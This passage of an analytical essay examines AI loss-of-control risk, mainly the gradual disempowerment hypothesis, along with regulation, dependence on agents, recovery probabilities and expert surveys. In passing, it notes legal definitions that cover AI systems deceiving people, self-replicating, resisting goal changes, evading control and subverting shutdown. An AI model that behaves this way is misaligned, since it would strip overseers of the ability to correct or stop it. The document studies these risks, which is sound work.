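Article 14 does not apply yet. Amendments published on EUR-Lex in July 2026 postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that deploys a loan agent before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design might never have to comply.

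The EU code and SB 53 are aimed at developers, who may not know that a customer has let its investigators go. The code defines loss of control by what people can no longer do, but the causes it lists are mostly things a model might do, such as deceiving people, replicating itself or resisting changes to its goals. Elsewhere it lists the level of human oversight, the number of users and interactions between AI systems as possible sources of risk. A developer could therefore assess dependence under the code, but the code does not specifically call for this. Developers may also show that they comply with the AI Act without following the code, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

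SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. One type of incident is a model evading the control of its developer or user, which is active loss. Another is a model carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be a crime such as theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight". Oversight could be missing because people had stopped checking. But harm that builds up slowly across thousands of customers is probably not a single incident, so the insurer's underpayments would not count however large they became. Developers must also report any loss of control that causes death or injury, but the law does not define "loss of control".

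Proposals in the US Congress have a similar focus. Stix and colleagues quote a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025. Its definition of loss of control lists ways a system might misbehave, such as exceeding its intended scope or subverting a shutdown. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would set standards for independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

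By early December there were three major proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could cover some of the harm agents do when nobody is checking them. None of the three would require companies that use agents to keep a fallback.

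### Whether such duties cost too much

Any duty to keep a fallback would slow the adoption of agents that may be better than the people they replace. If the bank's agent stops €50,000 more fraud a month than its investigators, a three-month wait for a rehearsal allows €150,000 of avoidable fraud. Such duties also favour large firms. A bank with a tenth of the customers would pay much more than a tenth of the cost, because it would still need a plan, a tested rule and enough investigators to cover for illness. It might go without agents while its bigger rivals used them, or buy from whichever large supplier offered the most complete paperwork.

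Lawmakers can partly answer this objection by scaling the duties. DORA requires firms to manage supplier risk in proportion to the importance of each dependence, so the bank would not need an exit plan for its marketing emails. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the FRONTIER Act would also vary its requirements by developer size.

Preparation may also cost little compared with the losses it prevents. Weekly practice and two rehearsals a year cost the bank about €120,000 in wages. If an unprepared withdrawal would cost €3 million more than a prepared one, the spending is worthwhile when the chance of having to withdraw is above 4% a year. The bank might spend the money without any law. But if much of the harm would fall on its customers, or if its rivals kept no fallback, it would probably spend too little unless the duty applied to every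 bank.

Preparation might even speed up adoption. The *Singapore Consensus* describes uncertainty about agents' reliability and security as a barrier to their use, and a bank that knows it can take a task back from an agent risks less by trying one. This argument for preparing well is plausible, but it isn't evidence that a legal duty would help.

Exempting small firms creates a different problem if hundreds of them rely on the same supplier. Under DORA, regulators can designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial sector, partly because it would be hard to replace, and then supervise it directly. If the supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, regulators can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it does so, for up to six months. This shifts some of the burden from small banks to a company that can handle it, though a supervised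 supplier can still fail.

Small banks could also share a pool of trained investigators, which would be cheaper for each bank and would work well if their agents failed at different times. But if ten similar banks shared a pool large enough to cover two, and all lost the same supplier on the same day, the pool could handle only a fifth of their payments.

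## Judging whether the loss of control could become permanent

A bank that loses control of its agents can hire investigators from another bank, its regulator can intervene, and its customers can move their money. If people lost control across companies and governments at the same time, there would be no outsiders left to help, and the loss might be permanent. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that AI could cause such a loss step by step, as it replaces human participation in institutions.

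### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest statement of the hypothesis. They do not assume that any AI system seeks power or that AI systems conspire. Their argument has six steps:

1. The economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because all three need human work and thought.
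3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the economy, the state or culture already rewards results that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The three affect one another, so a loss of influence in one leads to losses in the others.
6. If this went far enough, people could no longer command resources or affect what happens, and might be unable even to keep themselves alive.

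The second step is easy to overlook because people have always been needed. Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year, £70 billion of it from taxes on wages and workers' spending. A strike that stopped half of all paid work would cost the government about £35 billion a year for as long as it lasted, so ministers have good reason to negotiate. If agents later took over most work and taxes from workers brought in only £10 billion, the same strike would cost it £5 billion a year. Citizens would have the same legal rights as before, but ministers would lose much less by ignoring citizens. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to have little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented.

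Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. If wages fell to a small share of income, companies would do better by serving the agents' owners or selling to other companies' agents. In culture, people once had to create and pass on every song, rumour and political slogan, which gave them some say in what spread. AI can now write and recommend such material, and provide companionship. A government or company could use it to spread ideas that suit its purposes, and people would find it harder to organise opposition.

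The fourth step needs no new incentives. Insurers could always save money by underpaying claims, but an adjuster might have noticed an unfair payout or refused to approve it.

People normally use one institution to correct another. If companies treat workers badly, voters can elect a government that regulates them. But companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, which may win them weaker rules and still higher profits. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that people would coordinate in time even if they saw what was happening.

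Oil-rich states offer a rough test of the claim about governments, because they can also raise money without much help from their citizens. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil wealth tends to make states less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered its oil, and it has remained one, so a government's need for its citizens' taxes cannot be the only thing that keeps it responsive. But Norway still needs people to staff its ministries, courts and army, and AI could eventually replace many of them too.

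Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial but do not estimate its probability. Much of their argument depends on AI becoming more competitive than people in almost every role. If people remained better at a large share of valuable work, employers and governments would still need them.

### How competition erodes control

Hendrycks and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at competition between companies and between states. They describe an "erosion of control" in which AI systems start by writing emails and handling administration, then run projects and departments, and finally manage supply chains too large for any person to follow. Once some companies use AI to work faster, others need more of it to keep up. People who try to oversee the systems find only that business now moves faster than they can understand.

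In the next stage, called irreversible entanglement, people have lost the skills they would need to take over, and essential services would collapse without AI. The problem is worse for armed forces, since a country that removed AI from its military could be defeated by one that had not. People give up control through many small decisions that each save time or money, without anyone staging a coup.

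The passage describes a scenario and gives little evidence that each stage must lead to the next. It explains well why a single company or country would struggle to turn back. Neither insurer in the earlier delegation game would hold back alone for the same reason. The passage gives less explanation of why companies and countries could not all agree to turn back together, or why people could never rebuild the skills. The loss of control would be "irreversible" only if both claims were true.

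### What has to be added to dependence

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to restore it. People could be disempowered in this sense while remaining numerous and prosperous. Depending on AI, delegating decisions for a time or losing control for a limited period would not by itself meet the definition.

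To have meaningful influence, people must be able to use their institutions to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates. They do not need to supervise every action or understand every system, just as governing a market does not require following every trade.

A gradual path to permanent loss would then have three stages. People first transfer important decisions to AI, then lose meaningful influence, and finally lose every realistic means of regaining it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each stage must be shown separately, because evidence for one does not establish the next. Most of the evidence in earlier sections, such as the executives who said their companies would struggle without AI, concerns the first stage. The insurer reached something like the second stage in one department.

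Evidence for the third stage is much harder to find, partly because people have often recovered from a severe loss of influence. Portugal's dictatorship had lasted more than 40 years when junior army officers overthrew it in April 1974, and troops sent to stop them refused to fire. An observer in 1970 who saw how little influence the population had over its government would have been wrong to call the loss permanent.

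The Portuguese case also shows why recovery might be harder from a loss involving AI. The government fell because it needed soldiers, and the soldiers could refuse. Several familiar ways of recovering control similarly rely on someone needing people:

| Way to recover | Why it can work now | How reliance on agents could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Election | Officials carry out a new government's orders | Departments rely on agents that ministers cannot replace or redirect |
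| Strike or boycott | Companies and governments lose income | Agents keep working, and workers' spending matters less |
| Refusal by soldiers or police | Leaders need people to enforce orders | Automated weapons and surveillance need fewer people |
| Returning work to people | Enough people know how to do it | Skills, tools and suppliers have disappeared |

For the loss to be permanent, all of these methods, and any that nobody has thought of yet, would have to keep failing. Even a low chance of recovery makes permanent loss unlikely if it persists. Suppose that after losing control, people have a 10% chance of regaining it in any decade. The chance that they are still without it is 35% after a century and about 0.5% after five centuries. This would be a terrible loss for several generations, but it would almost certainly end.

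If the chance of recovery is instead 10% in the first decade and halves every decade after that, because skills disappear and institutions adapt to the new arrangement, the chance that people never recover is about 81%. During the first decade, nobody could tell the two cases apart. Sienicki and Sienicki use Q for the probability that people keep or regain meaningful influence. Measured from the moment of the loss, Q is practically 100% in the first case and about 19% in the second.

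Anyone arguing that the loss of control would be permanent therefore has to explain why recovery would keep getting harder. One reason to expect this is that going back can become more expensive, as it did for the insurer as its adjusters left. But better tools might also make it easier to stop depending on one generation of agents, and people might grow less willing to accept the arrangement once they saw its results. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that failing to recover by a particular date would not prove that a loss was permanent.

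### Electricity and other past technologies

One view is that dependence on agents is nothing new. Modern societies depend completely on electricity, yet they still regulate it, tax it and decide where to build power stations. People also predicted that earlier machines would bring disaster, but those machines mostly made people richer.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the electricity grid to make the opposite point, that nobody can switch it off without immense harm. Both comparisons are fair, because people can correct the grid piece by piece and never need to switch all of it off. The objection therefore holds only for agents that people can correct in the same way, and they can't correct the insurer's agents like that.

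Kulveit and colleagues would also point out that past machines replaced particular kinds of work, and people moved to other kinds that the machines could not do. Electricity even gave some workers more bargaining power. In January 1974, during a dispute with coal miners, the British government limited most businesses' use of electricity to three days a week, and it lost office in March. The country depended on electricity and therefore on miners, whom the government could not replace. Agents that could do almost any job would remove this protection, though some of it would remain if the agents still needed many people to run and repair them.

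No previous technology has permanently taken control away from people, which gives the objection some support. But this is weak evidence about a technology that can do most of the work of governing, managing and persuading, because no earlier technology could.

### Agents that help people keep control

If developers can make each agent do what its user wants, people could ask their agents whether they are losing influence and how to stop it. Agents could also draft agreements, check that others were keeping them and explain complicated policies to voters. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a similar objection in a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He doubted that the failure it describes was plausible if developers could align individual AI systems with their designers' intentions at little extra cost.

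*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that aligning individual systems would not be enough. An agent that faithfully serves a company will help it replace workers and lobby against regulation, if that is what the company wants. In a follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit compared some replies to a shell game because they keep changing where human influence is supposed to come from. Asked how people will keep influence over the economy, those making these replies say the state will redistribute wealth. Asked why the state would do so, they point to voters or culture, although AI may be weakening those as well.

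Whether helpful agents would be enough depends on why people fail to coordinate. Suppose two insurers both want to keep enough adjusters, but neither can trust the other to do so. Their agents could count the adjusters at both companies every week and draft a contract with penalties that a court could enforce. Since both insurers would benefit, making negotiation and monitoring easier would solve the problem. Agents would help far less if one side gained from the other's loss. An insurer that profits from underpaying its customers would have little reason to act on a warning that they are losing influence, and it can afford more agents than they can.

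The objection also assumes that people would act on the warning. An agent could tell the insurer's board that in eight months the company will no longer be able to take back claims handling. The board might still prefer to cut costs this year, just as managers sometimes ignore human advisers.

This is probably the most important disagreement about the hypothesis, because it concerns what happens if researchers solve much of the technical problem of alignment. Greenblatt's side is right only if agents serve ordinary people as well as they serve large organisations, and if institutions enforce the resulting agreements. Kulveit's side has to explain why nearly everyone, even with excellent advice, would continue towards an outcome that hardly anyone wants.

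### Owners and governments with legal power

People own the companies that deploy agents, and governments can regulate, tax or ban them. An owner can dismiss an AI manager without having to persuade it. As long as agents obey the law, it seems some people will always be in charge.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss an argument by Beren Millidge that owning capital will not preserve human power. An owner who cannot understand a business must rely on whoever manages it, and may gradually lose influence over it while still collecting dividends. Europe's landed aristocrats were very rich when industrialisation began, but much of their power passed to people who knew how to use the new machines. The insurer's board was in a similar position.

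Legal power also depends on people obeying the law. A court can order a company to stop using an agent, but someone has to carry out the order, and officials will hesitate if doing so would stop hospitals or power stations from working. Governments do sometimes accept serious drawbacks, as the Pentagon did when it removed Claude. But the Pentagon could turn to other AI suppliers, which would not help a government that wanted to reduce its dependence on AI altogether.

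Perhaps owners and officials would keep control. Humanity would then not have lost control to AI, but most people might still have lost it. A small group that owned the agents would depend less on everyone else's work, taxes or military service. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence must be distributed among people for humanity to count as having it. The objection may reassure someone who cares only that humans remain in charge, but it will not reassure someone who cares about democracy.

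### Slow adoption

Companies and governments usually take years to change how they work. This is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption, which happens only as fast as people and institutions change. Factories took about four decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have a similar amount of time to notice and correct problems with AI. They also expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI.

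They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Later in 2025, they and the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both groups agreed that AI would not remain a normal technology if developers soon built and deployed systems that could do nearly everything people can. This narrows the dispute with Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument concerns machines that can replace people in almost every role.

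AI has since made rapid progress, for example in mathematics, but the slow-adoption argument does not depend on slow research, so adoption figures are a better test of it. In KPMG's survey, the share of organisations with deployed agents more than doubled during 2025. That is much faster than factories adopted electric motors, though deploying an agent somewhere in a company is a much smaller change than rebuilding the company around it.

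Slow adoption makes a sudden loss of control less likely. It helps less with a gradual one, because the slow changes that make agents useful can also make them hard to remove. Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that today's agents are much more capable than they are reliable, and that this gap protects people from a sudden takeover for now. But he expects companies to close the gap largely by rebuilding human work around AI, and he worries more about that rebuilding than about a rebellion. Similarly, once factory owners had arranged their buildings around electric motors, they could not easily have gone back to steam.

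Time to correct a problem also helps only if people notice it while they can still act. In the earlier example of a company whose exit cost rose over 18 months, managers had about eight months to discover the harm. If adoption took three times as long, they would have about two years, which would be enough for the insurer to learn of its underpayments. Two years might not be enough for a country to recognise that its voters were losing influence, since voters may disagree for decades about why a government ignores them.

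### Who is harmed by delegating less

Caution about agents can hurt people too. Skorburg reports that by June 2026 Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 270 million miles, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance on the same roads. If a city banned driverless taxis because it feared depending on them, some of its residents would be injured as a result. People could also miss out on better medical diagnoses or faster decisions on benefits, and the poorest would often lose most because they cannot pay for a human expert instead.

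Kulveit and colleagues could reply that too much caution is easier to correct than too little. A city that adopts driverless taxis five years late suffers avoidable injuries during those years but can still adopt them, while a society that permanently loses control cannot try again. This is a good reason to give extra weight to permanent outcomes. But if the imagined loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it could justify almost any restriction, including ones that certainly harm people now. The argument requires a credible estimate of how likely the loss is, which nobody has.

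People can often use automated systems and still keep the ability to withdraw from them. A city can welcome driverless taxis and keep enough ambulance and bus drivers in practice to manage without automated vehicles in an emergency. The bank in the previous section likewise kept both its agents and a working fallback. The two goals conflict more sharply where human involvement makes a service worse, as it would if a hospital let doctors overrule a more accurate system just to stay in practice. Someone then has to decide how many extra errors to accept today to keep the ability to withdraw, and which patients will receive worse treatment as a result.

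### How experts divide

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey that covers this risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. From September to November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds, and 214 completed all three. For each of the 24 risks they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause by 2030.

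One of the 24 risks was loss of human agency and autonomy. Its definition covers people delegating important decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that reduce human control, in ways that may leave people feeling disempowered or mentally weaker. Of the 272 experts, 127 said they had relevant knowledge of this risk. More experts said this about only two other risks.

Loss of human agency was not among the five most severe risks, which were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. It also missed the top five when all the experts chose up to three risks that worried them most. But the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths,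 losses of over $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy.

The experts ranked two closely related risks differently. Power centralisation came fourth for severity, with an 18% chance of catastrophic harm without further precautions and 11% with them. Overreliance and unsafe use came only 20th for severity, but eighth among the experts' top concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some concerns may not fit their severity scale, or that experts may worry more about prominent risks outside their own field.

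The study is weak evidence about permanent loss because Saeri and colleagues never asked experts about permanence. A country could lose $100 billion to an AI failure and recover within a few years, while a permanent loss of control could be well under way by 2030 without having killed anyone. The researchers acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine harms such as cyberattacks than gradual social change, which could have lowered the rating for loss of agency. Having experts rate only risks in their own areas could have raised it, as could relying on volunteers, who may be more worried about AI risk than their colleagues.

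Experts on a subject also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament in which forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That figure does not cover futures in which people survive but lose control of AI.

In the written comments, one expert gave loss of human agency a 10% chance of catastrophic harm without further precautions and 5% with them, and explained that cheap controls rarely address gradual disempowerment. Another expected the risk to be neglected over the next five years, even though that may be when people can still avoid the worst outcomes. The same expert feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to turn them off to find out what had gone wrong. They compared releasing these agents to introducing an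 invasive species. These are personal judgements, and other experts who rated the same risk may have disagreed.

Estimates by individual researchers vary even more. Kulveit and colleagues cite Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who sees about a 50% chance of a closely related danger, in which industries that no longer need people gradually crowd them out. This is also a personal estimate, not one based on a model or a record of past cases. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely active loss of control is, and gives no expert consensus on the gradual kind.

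Part of this disagreement may come from multiplying several uncertain estimates. Suppose one person thinks there is a 60% chance that AI replaces people in most important roles, a 40% chance that people then lose meaningful influence, and a 25% chance that they can never recover it. Multiplied together, these give a 6% chance of permanent loss. Someone who puts the three steps at 90%, 70% and 80% gets about 50%. The two disagree most about recovery, the step with the least evidence. If both put that step at 25%, their estimates would be 6% and about 16%.
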